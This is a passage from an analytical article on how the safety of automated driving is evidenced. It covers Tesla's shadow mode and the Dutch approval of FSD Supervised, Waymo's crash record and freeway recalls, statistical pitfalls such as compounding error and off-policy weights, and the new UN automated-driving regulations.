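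At an investor event in 2019, Musk said that the network watches and learns both when Autopilot is on and when it is off, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day Video & Dozens Of Quotes* (2019). In *Sure about that?*, a member of a Tesla owners' forum summarises an example from Andrej Karpathy, who then led Tesla's AI work. A network predicts that a car in the next lane is about to cut in, and about three seconds later another program checks whether it did.

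All of this evidence comes from Tesla, directly or through people repeating its claims. It suggests that Tesla has likely run some features silently and used the results to improve them, but it does not establish that a complete driving system ran this way for billions of miles. Tesla has apparently never published the accident comparison that Musk promised.

### What silent running measures well

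Karpathy's example suits shadow mode because what the other car does next shows whether the prediction was right, so nobody has to label the recording. Because the prediction is about that other car, it also hardly matters that the software was not driving. The same goes for many perception errors, such as misjudging the distance to a vehicle that the car reaches a moment later.

False alarms are also easy to count. If the software would have braked hard for a bridge and the driver passed under it at full speed, the software was wrong. It is less clear who was right when the driver brakes and the software would not have. The software may have missed a child, or the driver may have been looking for a parking space. Shadow mode can identify disagreements to review, but someone still has to judge them.

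A large fleet also encounters rare situations. At 15 million miles a day, something that happens once in 10 million miles will happen more than once a day on average. Engineers can turn each recording into a test for later versions, but they need a signal to pick it out from the rest of that day's driving. If the software fails to detect a strange object and the driver steers calmly around it, the recording may look like ordinary driving.

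Musk's accident comparison is much harder to make. After a real crash, engineers can see whether the software would have braked sooner. But the crashes the software would have caused never happen, because a person is driving, so engineers have to infer them from disagreements between the software and the driver. The resulting count will tend to include the crashes the software would have avoided and miss some of those it would have caused.

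### Compounding error

Suppose the software would steer the car on a heading half a degree too far left on a motorway at 30 metres per second. In shadow mode, the human driver keeps the car in the middle of its lane, and the record shows only a small, repeated disagreement. If the software were steering and did not correct itself, the car would drift sideways at 26 centimetres per second. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 85 centimetres on each side, so it would reach the line in a little over three seconds. Software trained on good drivers may also have seen few examples of how to recover from that position.

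Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved a general version of this in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). A policy learns to copy an expert. In the situations that the expert gets into, it makes a wrong decision with probability ε per step. If each step costs at most 1, then over T steps:

cost of the policy ≤ cost of the expert + ε · T²

There are T chances to make a first mistake, each with probability at most about ε, and a mistake can spoil up to T steps, so the expected number of spoiled steps is at most about ε · T². A shadow test can estimate ε, as long as the driver's decision counts as the right one.

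At ten decisions a second, one minute of driving is 600 steps. Let ε be one in 10,000. The table gives the expected number of bad steps.

| Situation | One minute | Two minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode: the driver keeps the car on course | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| In control, recovering two seconds after each mistake | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| In control, never recovering | 18 | 69 |
| Ross and Bagnell's upper limit | 36 | 144 |

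The same shadow record is compatible with every row. Without recovery, the software does about 300 times as badly in the first minute as you would predict from the record, and doubling the time nearly quadruples the damage, whereas with recovery it only doubles it. Most driving software presumably recovers from most small errors, so the T² growth is a worst case. But the difference between 1.2 and 18 depends on how well the software recovers, which the data don't show because the driver makes the corrections.

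Ross and Bagnell later proposed a remedy with Geoffrey Gordon. The learned policy acts, the expert says what it should have done in the situations it reaches, and those answers are used in the next round of training. This requires giving the policy some control, which shadow mode rules out.

### Off-policy evaluation

Statisticians have a way to estimate how an untried policy would do from records of another one, called off-policy evaluation. Its basic form gives more weight to recorded drives in which the driver happened to act as the new policy would:

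weight of a drive = product over all steps of (new policy's probability of the recorded action ÷ driver's probability of it)

estimate = average over the drives of (weight × outcome)

This gives the right answer on average, without any model of the road, if the driver has some chance of taking any action the new policy might take and the records contain what the driver responded to. Analysts also have to know how likely the driver was to take each action, which they can only estimate when the driver is a person.

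Long drives cause a worse problem. Suppose that at each step the driver brakes lightly with probability 0.2 and otherwise holds speed, while the new policy would brake with probability 0.3. A step with braking multiplies the weight by 0.3/0.2 = 1.5, and a step without it by 0.7/0.8 = 0.875. The average multiplier is exactly 1, as it should be:

0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.875 = 1

The average of its square is slightly more:

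0.2 × 1.5² + 0.8 × 0.875² = 1.0625

By a common rule of thumb, dividing the number of drives by 1.0625ᵀ gives the number of equally weighted drives that would be as informative. For a million recorded drives:

- One second each (10 steps): worth about 545,000 drives.
- Ten seconds (100 steps): about 2,300.
- One minute (600 steps): far less than one. It would take about 6 × 10¹⁵ recordings to be worth a single drive.

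In a typical minute, the driver brakes at 120 of the 600 steps, and the weight is about one five-millionth. The weights still average 1 because a few very rare drives have enormous weights, but even a million recordings will probably contain none of them.

These two policies are quite similar. If the new policy always picks one action in a given situation, any step where the driver did something else reduces the weight of the whole drive to zero. With 99% agreement at each step, only about one minute in 400 would keep a nonzero weight, and those would probably be minutes when little happened. Newer estimators combine the weights with a learned model of what follows each action, which makes the estimate steadier but also makes its accuracy depend partly on the model.

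### Replaying recorded drives

Log replay puts the software in control of a simulated car in a reconstruction of a recorded drive. The road, the signals and the other road users come from the recording, while the car goes where the software steers it. This closes the control loop for the car's own motion, so the half-degree steering error would show up within seconds.

In the simplest kind of replay, all other road users move exactly as recorded. Suppose the original car drove at 20 metres per second with another car 20 metres behind at the same speed, and the new software slows to 15 metres per second. The car behind keeps its recorded speed and hits the simulated car after four seconds, although a real driver would almost certainly have slowed down.

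Replay can also hide danger. If a cyclist in the recording waited because the human driver was obviously not going to stop, the cyclist still waits in the replay, even when the new software slows down in a way that would have led a real cyclist to cross.

Developers can replace the recorded road users with models that react, but the result then depends on whether those models behave like people in near-collisions, where data are scarcest. Camera images raise a similar problem, because a car that leaves its recorded path needs views that no camera recorded. Replay is therefore most convincing for questions about the first seconds after the software departs from the recording, such as whether it would have braked in time once a pedestrian had already stepped out.

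### The Dutch approval of April 2026

Supervised driving avoids the main limit of shadow mode because the software controls the car, so its errors can build up until a person takes over. As far as the regulator has described it, the evidence behind Tesla's first European approval comes from supervised driving. The regulator's description does not mention shadow mode.

On 10 April 2026 RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) Supervised for use in the Netherlands. RDW stressed that the car is not self-driving. The driver remains responsible and must stay in control. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must be ready to take it back immediately, and sensors check that their eyes are on the road.

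These systems fall under UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers "driver control assistance systems". Driverless systems have separate UN rules. Assessment consists of an audit of the manufacturer's documents, physical tests on tracks and public roads, and monitoring in service. According to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving*, FSD Supervised does not fully comply with the regulation, so the Dutch used a European exemption for new technology, which requires an equivalent level of safety. ArenaEV's *Tesla's self-driving dreams hit regulatory potholes and licensing dead ends* reports that Tesla argued for an exemption by saying that some of the rules are outdated and that complying with all of them would make the system "unsafe and unusable".

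RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, which followed a parliamentary debate in June, gives the fullest official account of the evidence. The authority examined the system for more than 18 months. It carried out over 1,000 test runs of its own and spent more than 3,000 hours testing on tracks and public roads. It also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe with FSD Supervised, compared test cars that had the system with recent Teslas without it, and had its own experts review Tesla's statistical analysis.

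That is a serious test, but it covered only 1.8 million kilometres (1.1 million miles). Kalra and Paddock calculate that showing a system matches the American injury rate would take 3.9 million miles without an injury. Even a perfect record over 1.1 million miles therefore could not have shown how often people get hurt, let alone killed.

RDW adds that nearly 40,000 Teslas with the system had since driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". It does not define a relevant incident or make clear whether the system was on the whole time. If it was, and nobody died, the 3/p rule gives an upper limit of about 20 deaths per 100 million miles, about 18 times the American benchmark. That limit would apply to the system and its drivers together.

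In April, RDW called the system safer than other driver assistance systems because it strictly monitors the driver, but in a later explanation RDW called it only "at least as safe". Neither statement compares the system with an attentive person driving without assistance.

### The driver as the safety monitor

In this arrangement the driver acts as a runtime monitor. Better software can make the driver less effective, as with the automatic monitor that Terrosi and colleagues tested, in this case because people relax. Suppose the software makes one dangerous mistake every 1,000 kilometres and the driver catches 99.9% of these mistakes, so one gets through every million kilometres. If an update halves the rate of mistakes but drivers then catch only 99.5%, one gets through every 400,000 kilometres.

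In the introduction to Regulation 171, UNECE warns that the better the system, the more a driver is likely to trust it and the less closely they may supervise it. It also concedes that driver monitoring looks for physical signs and cannot directly tell whether a driver's mind has wandered. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that a US congressman asked the federal safety regulator whether Tesla's monitoring works. RDW points out that the European and American versions are not comparable. This is a fair objection to applying either American failures or American safety statistics to the European version.

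Tests with professional drivers do not show how owners will behave after months of uneventful trips. The European Transport Safety Council, a campaigning body, raised this point in *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026). It also asked whether RDW had tested the system at night, how the monitoring treats a driver holding a phone, and what evidence shows a benefit beyond the emergency braking and lane-keeping that European cars must have.

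### The dispute over EU-wide recognition

Other EU countries may accept the Dutch approval without repeating the assessment. Slovenia did so without testing the system, according to The Next Web's *Slovenia becomes the sixth EU country to clear Tesla's FSD*. By early December, twelve countries had recognised it. A committee of the member states is due to vote on EU-wide approval on 15 December. Approval needs the support of at least 15 countries with 65% of the EU's population. If the proposal fails, the national approvals lapse after six months, Jakobi writes.

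Germany's transport minister backed EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software in October (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software*). France first said it would oppose the system as it then stood, and later said it would run its own tests. On 4 December its transport minister said France would vote in favour, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026).

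By then, Tesla had responded to the objections by renaming the product Tesla Assisted Driving, tightening the driver monitoring and cutting the amount by which the car may exceed the speed limit from 50% to 10%. In a 50 km/h zone, that lowers the maximum from 75 to 55 km/h. Drivers now have to hold the wheel at speeds above 130 km/h.

The safety council (ETSC) also objects to the procedure. It argues in *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* that the vote amounts to a major policy decision on hands-off driving, made in closed meetings where outsiders cannot ask questions.

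Much of the dispute is over data the public cannot see. *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data Secret* (Kirkham and Mannes, 2026) reports that Tesla had pressed RDW since late 2024 to keep the documents confidential. RDW told Kirkham and Mannes that publishing the details would violate Tesla's commercial secrets, but European experts on vehicle-safety law said RDW was withholding far too much on those grounds.

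Reporters obtained safety studies that Tesla had sent to European regulators, and seven traffic-safety researchers assessed them, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026). Tesla had compared cars driven with FSD by its own engineering drivers with Teslas driven by ordinary owners. The FSD cars had covered too few miles to compare crash rates, so Tesla instead counted events such as honking, hard braking, sharp cornering and failing to use indicators. The researchers considered hard braking a reasonable if imperfect sign of danger, and honking and indicator use poor ones. All seven said the study provided no evidence that FSD prevents fatal crashes.

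Tesla did not answer the reporters' detailed questions. RDW would not comment on the European study, but had said earlier that it did not rely on Tesla's American statistics. The study's weaknesses therefore count against Tesla's public claims more than against the Dutch decision, which may rest on better data.

### What an outsider can conclude

A competent authority's approval gives people who cannot see the evidence themselves some evidence that a system is acceptable. The strength of that evidence depends on how readily the authority rejects unacceptable systems. Suppose 80% of the systems that manufacturers submit are acceptable, and the authority approves all of those. If it also approves 10% of the unacceptable ones, an approved system has a 98% chance of being acceptable. If it approves half of the unacceptable ones, the chance is 89%. If it eventually approves every system, the chance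 remains 80%, the same as before approval.

In the correspondence the reporters obtained, Tesla repeatedly tried to reduce the intensity of RDW's examination and had some success in setting its terms. Five experts on regulating automated vehicles who read the correspondence had concerns about RDW's impartiality. RDW says that contact with manufacturers is a routine part of assessment and does not compromise its independence. The correspondence makes it harder to treat the approval as a substitute for the data, though it doesn't show that the system is unsafe.

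The twelve recognitions do not amount to twelve separate assessments, because countries that relied on the Dutch work would share any mistake in it. A country that tests the system itself adds more evidence. Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency, may do this by examining how safe the system is in Finnish conditions.

Outsiders can also test what is visible from the driver's seat. Claims Journal reports that a Belgian safety group found the system often misreads speed limits. A small group of testers can expose common errors this way but cannot measure rare ones.

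RDW now requires Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly, so some of the missing evidence should already exist. The most useful information would be the kilometres driven with the system on, by type of road, the number of times drivers had to take over, and the definition of a relevant incident. Publishing this might embarrass a manufacturer, but competitors would learn little from it about how the manufacturer's software works.

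## Waymo: a driverless service extended in stages

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, publishes much of the data that outsiders lack for Tesla, including the miles its cars drive in each city and a list of their crashes. Its cars carry passengers without a driver to catch the software's mistakes, so Waymo has to argue before each release that the software is safe enough on its own. Outsiders can later judge that argument by the crash record.

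### The case before release

Waymo's stated goal is the "absence of unreasonable risk". Its staff look for hazards in the vehicle's design, its driving behaviour and the running of the service, and set acceptance criteria that each new version must meet. Waymo says it then explains its methods, measures and test results in a safety case, and separately analyses whether the whole process was appropriate.

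*Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) reports that Waymo treats these criteria as predictions until the cars are in service. For example, a team might predict from simulation that a new version will have fewer than one injury crash per million miles, but only driving can confirm it. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) therefore includes monitoring after release in the method.

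Some of the predictions come from "simulated deployments", a form of log replay, and others from tests of particular conflicts, such as a car pulling out. Waymo cannot repeat a large number of track tests for every release, so it runs many of these tests entirely in simulation. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) warns that some earlier simulators ignored errors in perception or accounted for them with a single correction factor. Software that is always given the other car's exact position will brake in time more often.

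In the first stage, trained operators sat at the wheel and took over when they saw trouble. After each takeover, engineers wanted to know what would have happened otherwise. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes how they worked this out for cars in the Phoenix area:

1. Start a simulation with the car's position, speed and sensor data from just before the takeover.
2. Let the software that was running that day continue to drive.
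3. Check whether the simulated car ever overlaps with the recorded position of another road user.
4. If the others would have reacted to the car, model their behaviour too.

This is better evidence than shadow mode provides, because the software was driving until the takeover and got into the situation by itself. The last step is the least certain, since a model that assumes very alert drivers would predict far fewer collisions.

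### Fatal crashes in Chandler

Waymo also tested its software in simulations of real fatal crashes. In a study published in 2021, its researchers reconstructed 72 crashes from 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, part of the area where Waymo first offered rides. In each simulation, the software replaced either the person who had started the conflict (the initiator) or the person who had to respond (the responder). The researchers ran 91 simulations, 52 with the software in the initiator's role and 39 in the responder's.

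Waymo reports that the software avoided every crash in the initiator's role and 82% in the responder's role. The first result is only modest evidence of safety, because an initiator can often avoid the crash just by obeying the speed limit and traffic lights. By the 3/p rule, the 52 successes in that role are also consistent with a failure rate of up to about 6%.

The responder's task is harder, and the result depends on what the other driver does. In the simulations, the other driver followed the reconstructed path regardless of what the Waymo car did, as other road users do in the simplest kind of log replay. This assumption is reasonable for a drunk driver who runs a red light without looking. If the driver would have reacted, however, it can make the software look worse or better than it is.

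A later study compared the software with a model of an attentive driver, which Waymo calls NIEON (non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict). In a smaller set of the Chandler crashes, the model avoided 62.5% and Waymo's software avoided 75%, which would be 10 and 12 crashes out of 16. The model is a demanding benchmark in one respect, because no real driver always watches the right spot.

A small change in the model's assumed reaction time can change which of the two drivers performs better in the comparison. Suppose a car at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) brakes at 7 m/s² for an obstacle 25 metres ahead. If the driver reacts in half a second, the car stops after 23.6 metres, but if the driver takes a full second, the car hits the obstacle at about 9 metres per second.

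People caused all of these crashes, so the set includes crashes the software might prevent but none that only the software would cause. The accident comparison Musk proposed for Tesla has the same limitation.

### Oversampling dangerous moments

To estimate how often software would crash in ordinary traffic, engineers have to simulate ordinary traffic, and almost all of it is uneventful. They can avoid most of this work by making dangerous moments far more common in the simulator than on the road, then giving each result a smaller weight. Statisticians call this importance sampling:

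crash rate = average over simulated miles of (weight × number of crashes)

weight = probability of those events on the road ÷ their probability in the simulator

Suppose another car cuts in dangerously once in 100,000 miles, and the software crashes in one of every 1,000 such cases (both figures are invented). The true rate is then one crash per 100 million miles, so simulating natural traffic would take about ten billion miles to produce 100 crashes. If the simulator instead produces one such cut-in every mile, it takes about 100,000 miles. Each crash is then given a weight of 1/100,000, because the simulator made cut-ins 100,000 times more frequent. The estimate is 100 × 10⁻⁵ / 10⁵ = 10⁻⁸ crashes per mile, which equals the true rate.

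Long drives cause the same problem as in off-policy evaluation, because the weight is a product over all the steps. Shuo Feng and colleagues addressed this in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). Their simulated drivers behave naturally except at critical moments, so all other steps contribute a factor of 1. A network trained only on the critical moments learns when and how these drivers should misbehave. The team reported that this made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

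Later work has mostly tried to make the dangerous moments more realistic. *Flow to Rare Events* (2024) uses a neural network to learn how risky events are distributed in recordings of natural driving. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) describes CrashSim, which generates crashes where a driver forms an intention, notices the danger, reacts and then collides. Its simulated reactions are closer to those in real crashes than the reactions competing methods produce. Realistic reactions matter because simulated drivers who never react would cause too many crashes.

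The weights still depend on how common each event is on real roads. If the cut-ins in the example happen once in 20,000 miles, the true crash rate is five times the estimate. A hazard missing from the simulator is a worse problem, because no weight can correct for it. A simulator without coned-off lanes will never show a car entering one. Adding data from real crashes may not help either, because a car that drives through a closed lane and hits nobody does not appear in that data.

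### From Phoenix to other cities

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, then expanded to San Francisco and Los Angeles. It drove few miles in each city at first. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reports that annual driverless miles rose from 74,000 in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024 in Phoenix, and from 70,000 in 2022 to 13.5 million in 2024 in San Francisco.

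Waymo's early driverless miles could rule out a disastrous crash rate, but not much else. Waymo (2023) counted two collisions serious enough to report to the police in the first million miles. The 95% confidence interval for two events runs from 0.24 to 7.2, so the result was compatible with the human rate of 4.85 per million miles that Waymo later used. After 7.14 million miles, Waymo (2023) reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 2.78 for human drivers. That is about three crashes instead of the expected 20, a difference too large to be chance.

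Evidence from one city applies only partly to the next. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that Waymo had a higher crash rate than human drivers in Austin between 2021 and 2024, the exception in the study by Teoh and colleagues. Waymo had probably driven few driverless miles there by 2024. By June 2026 it had driven 21 million miles in Austin, with 84% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. Waymo (2026) added Atlanta to its analysis that month, and the city's results through June correspond to about seven injury crashes, compared with 56 expected for human drivers.

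### The crash record through June 2026

Waymo's latest comparison covers 271.3 million driverless miles. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, regardless of fault, compared with a human benchmark of 3.77. Over the whole distance, that is about 182 crashes, 82% fewer than the 1,023 expected at the benchmark rate. The table shows some of the crash types.

| Injury crashes | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
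|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Involving a single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |

Nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes are rear-end collisions, and in many of these the Waymo car was probably the one in front. Teoh and colleagues at IIHS, the insurers' road-safety institute, found that Waymo's cars ran into others 91% less often than human drivers did, while others ran into Waymo's cars only 40% less often.

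Chance alone cannot explain a difference this large. Waymo calculates 95% confidence intervals with standard methods for counts. With 182 crashes, the interval for the reduction is roughly 79% to 85% if the benchmark is treated as exact. Waymo reports a 95% reduction in crashes with serious injuries or deaths, but this is based on about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. The interval for that reduction is about 85% to 99%.

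The benchmark is the larger source of uncertainty. It comes from police reports, and Waymo raises it on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without this correction, the benchmark would fall to 2.56 and the reduction to 74%. Waymo also adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but not for the time of day.

Teoh and colleagues dealt with under-reporting differently, by reading the descriptions of 736 crashes involving highly automated cars from several companies and judging whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. By this measure, Waymo's rate of reportable crashes from 2021 to 2024 was 68% lower than that of human drivers. The judgements are subjective, and Waymo still supplied the mileage data, but the study makes it hard to attribute the whole benefit to Waymo's choice of method.

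Another objection is that the benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars. Koopman, in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, points out that new cars like Waymo's are much safer than the average car on the road, which is 12 years old. Waymo describes a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re that compared insurance claims over 25 million Waymo miles with those of human drivers. Injury claims were 90% lower than for drivers of newer cars and 92% lower than for drivers of all cars, so the age of the cars seems to explain little of the difference. Nobody has made a similar comparison with sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

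The record also combines many versions of the software, so it shows the service's average performance, and the latest release could be better or worse. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The comparison also leaves out freeways, which is the most important limitation for what happened later in 2026.

### What the record shows about deaths

Waymo states that it has not driven enough miles to compare fatal crashes. At the American rate used by Kalra and Paddock, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over 271 million miles. Even with no deaths over that distance, Waymo would fall just short of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock require. The national rate includes freeways and country roads, so it is only a rough guide to the risk on city streets.

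The low number of serious injuries is encouraging, particularly because the category includes deaths, but it doesn't establish that deaths have also fallen by 95%. A driver that never speeds or drinks avoids many of the usual causes of fatal crashes, but software might have rare failures that are unusually deadly. The Chandler simulations address the usual causes, but neither they nor the miles driven so far can rule out these rare failures.

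### Freeway closures and recalls

Waymo began offering public rides on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles in November 2025, according to CyberGuy's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*. Waymo documented the problems that followed in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it filed with NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency.

On 11 and 19 April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and entered planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its operations handled closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The software had either failed to recognise the closure or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo paused freeway driving, recalled 3,871 vehicles and changed the software, then began returning to freeways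 on 25 June.

The changes did not prevent further incidents. On 5 November, three cars entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred driverless Waymo cars from freeways, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered work zones. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in every market. According to Waymo, the construction-zone incidents on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions.

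Waymo announced two more recalls on 20 November. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that they cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the other concerns cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. One of the two still had no remedy at the end of November.

Two earlier recalls involved ordinary roads. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes cars that stopped for a school bus but moved off while its lights were still flashing. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), it describes cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. According to NHTSA, Waymo updated its maps and tightened the weather limits on its service while it worked on a permanent remedy for the flooding problem. In effect, it made the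 operational design domain smaller.

### Whether earlier stages could have exposed the faults

Years of driving on city streets could not have shown how Waymo's cars handle a closed freeway ramp. That driving did eventually reveal faults in how the cars respond to school buses and police officers, but a count of injury crashes includes such faults only when someone gets hurt. A car can enter a work zone many times before it hits a worker, so a team that watches only the crash rate will learn about this kind of fault late.

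Freeway tests with trained specialists at the wheel had a better chance of revealing the problem, but a test fleet is much smaller than a public service. The recall report lists 13 entries in roughly the first six months of public freeway rides. A test fleet that drove a twentieth as much would have had fewer than one on average, and could easily have had none.

Even if a specialist had taken over before the car entered a closed lane, the 2020 "what if" simulation might not have flagged the event. It checked whether the car would have hit another road user, and an empty closed lane has none. Engineers would have needed a separate check for whether the car would have entered a prohibited area.

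Simulation and track tests would probably have been the cheapest way to expose the fault. Roadworks are a familiar hazard, and the Phoenix closures were planned in advance, so the danger was foreseeable. The May failure would have been harder to find if it needed a combination, such as a closed lane beside another hazard that the software was trying to avoid, because testers would have had to put both in the same scenario.

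The later incidents are harder to excuse because Waymo knew by the end of April that its cars could miss a closure, and by June it had identified causes and changed the software. The November entries suggest that the evidence for the June changes was too weak. Koopman had warned that pressure from Alphabet to expand too fast could lead to a setback, but the recall report does not show that this happened here.

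The incidents also show a problem with counting miles. The 16 entries described above fall on only four days, because cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same closure. The 3/p rule assumes independent trials, but 100 cars passing one closure safely is closer to one success than to 100. Waymo therefore has to count different closures instead of cars or miles.

The staged approach did make it easier to pull back. Because freeways were a separate stage, Waymo could stop using them and continue rides on city streets. Pausing limits further harm, but it was partly luck that no construction worker was hurt before the pause.

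In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter writes that the DMV wants proof that the cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The overall crash rate cannot prove this. To show that its cars enter fewer than one in 1,000 closures, Waymo would need them to encounter about 3,000 different closures without entering any. It can collect some of these encounters now, because it is still testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel, and it can stage varied versions of the rest in simulation and on a track.

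## The UN rules on automated driving: a required mix of evidence

California's regulator could tell Waymo what to prove, but no US federal rule sets out how a company should prove that a driverless car is safe. In June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved two texts intended to do this, UN Regulation No. 185 (R185) and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26). Their technical content is largely the same, and both require a manufacturer to combine simulation, track tests, road tests and monitoring in a single safety case. They cover systems that do all the driving within a stated operational design domain, even if a person has to take over outside it. They do not cover Tesla's supervised system, because its driver remains responsible throughout.

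### Who has to comply, and when

The UN has two texts because vehicle rules fall under two treaties. R185 belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), regulations under this agreement bind the countries that apply them, and those countries recognise each other's approvals. GTR 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, China and Canada, and it serves only as a template. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country should start a process to adopt all or part of GTR 26, and has to notify the forum if it decides that it cannot adopt it.

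Twelve members, including the United States, China and the EU, voted for GTR 26 on 24 June, and Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained, according to the session report in *ADS* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's members of the text of R185 on 30 July. R185 will take effect around 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

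The treaties reflect two ways of regulating cars. Under type approval, which the EU uses, a public authority must approve a vehicle before anyone can sell it. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA intervenes later if it finds a defect. American law also requires federal vehicle standards to be specific and objective, which is hard to reconcile with a text built around safety cases. The law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy GTR 26 into its own rules. Waymo would then not need approval under GTR 26 to run its American service. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and work zones, and is taking comments until July 2027.

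Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, told NHTSA that safety cases without independent assessment could become "unreviewed self-attestations". Type approval avoids this, but one lenient or overstretched authority could open many markets to a system, which is also the worry about the Dutch approval of Tesla. At a January meeting reported in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the British delegate said, in answer to the Swiss delegate, that the draft's competence requirements for authorities apply only to the one that grants an approval, not to those that receive it from abroad.

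### What a manufacturer has to supply

A closed motorway lane, the hazard that caught Waymo out, shows what each part of the required evidence might contain.

- The safety management system is the company's set of procedures and responsibilities for controlling risk, from development until the cars leave service. It needs regular audits, both internal and independent. An auditor could ask who adds new kinds of roadworks to the tests, and who has the power to suspend motorway driving.
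- The safety case has to show that the system is free from unreasonable risk. One of its claims might be that the car stays out of closed lanes, which requires it to detect the cones, work out what they close off, and merge or stop in time.
- Tests have to take place in simulation, on a track and on real roads. Simulation can vary the layout of the cones thousands of times, track tests show how the real sensors respond to them, and road tests include closures that nobody at the company designed.
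- The manufacturer also has to show that its test environments are credible. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* mentions virtual testing tools specifically.
- Once the cars are in service, the manufacturer has to monitor them, investigate safety-relevant events and report these to the authority. Each car carries a data recorder for this purpose.

The authority can then audit this material, ask for demonstrations or require more tests. It also checks whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions, which clearly include planned roadworks.

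The management system requirement addresses a problem that more testing alone would not. Waymo's software changes in June did not prevent the incidents in November. An auditor could have asked in June what evidence the company required before it returned to motorways, and who had judged that evidence sufficient.

In March, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. This is sensible because a manufacturer can tune a car to pass a fixed list of tests, and no such list covers every hazard. But this approach makes the result depend heavily on the assessor's judgement.

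### How safe, and how much evidence

Sidley quotes the draft as requiring that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision", where ADS stands for automated driving system. Taken literally, this permits no failures, and no amount of testing could show that a system will never fail. The working standard is therefore that the system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but the draft doesn't give a number for how safe that is.

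A July 2026 proposal for the accompanying guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, leaves manufacturers to explain how they determine and apply this standard. They may compare the system with a model of a driver or check it against a list of good driving behaviours, and no approach counts as better than another. Their choice can greatly change how much driving is needed as evidence. If careful drivers caused deaths at half the average rate (an invented ratio), Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles without a death would become 550 million.

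The rules also don't specify how much evidence is required. One assessor might accept 300 different closures handled without a mistake, while another might require 3,000 and so tolerate only a tenth of the failure rate. Either could be a reasonable reading of the rules.

The regulators know that this part is unfinished. A British paper from September 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists requirements in R185 with no specific assessment provisions, and assessment provisions with no corresponding requirement. A European Commission paper lists generating evidence and testing whether a safety case is suitable among the matters that need further work. The guidance document may help, but its adoption is planned for March 2027, about two months after R185 takes effect. The first few approvals could therefore do much to settle how much evidence is enough.

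### Qualifying a simulator

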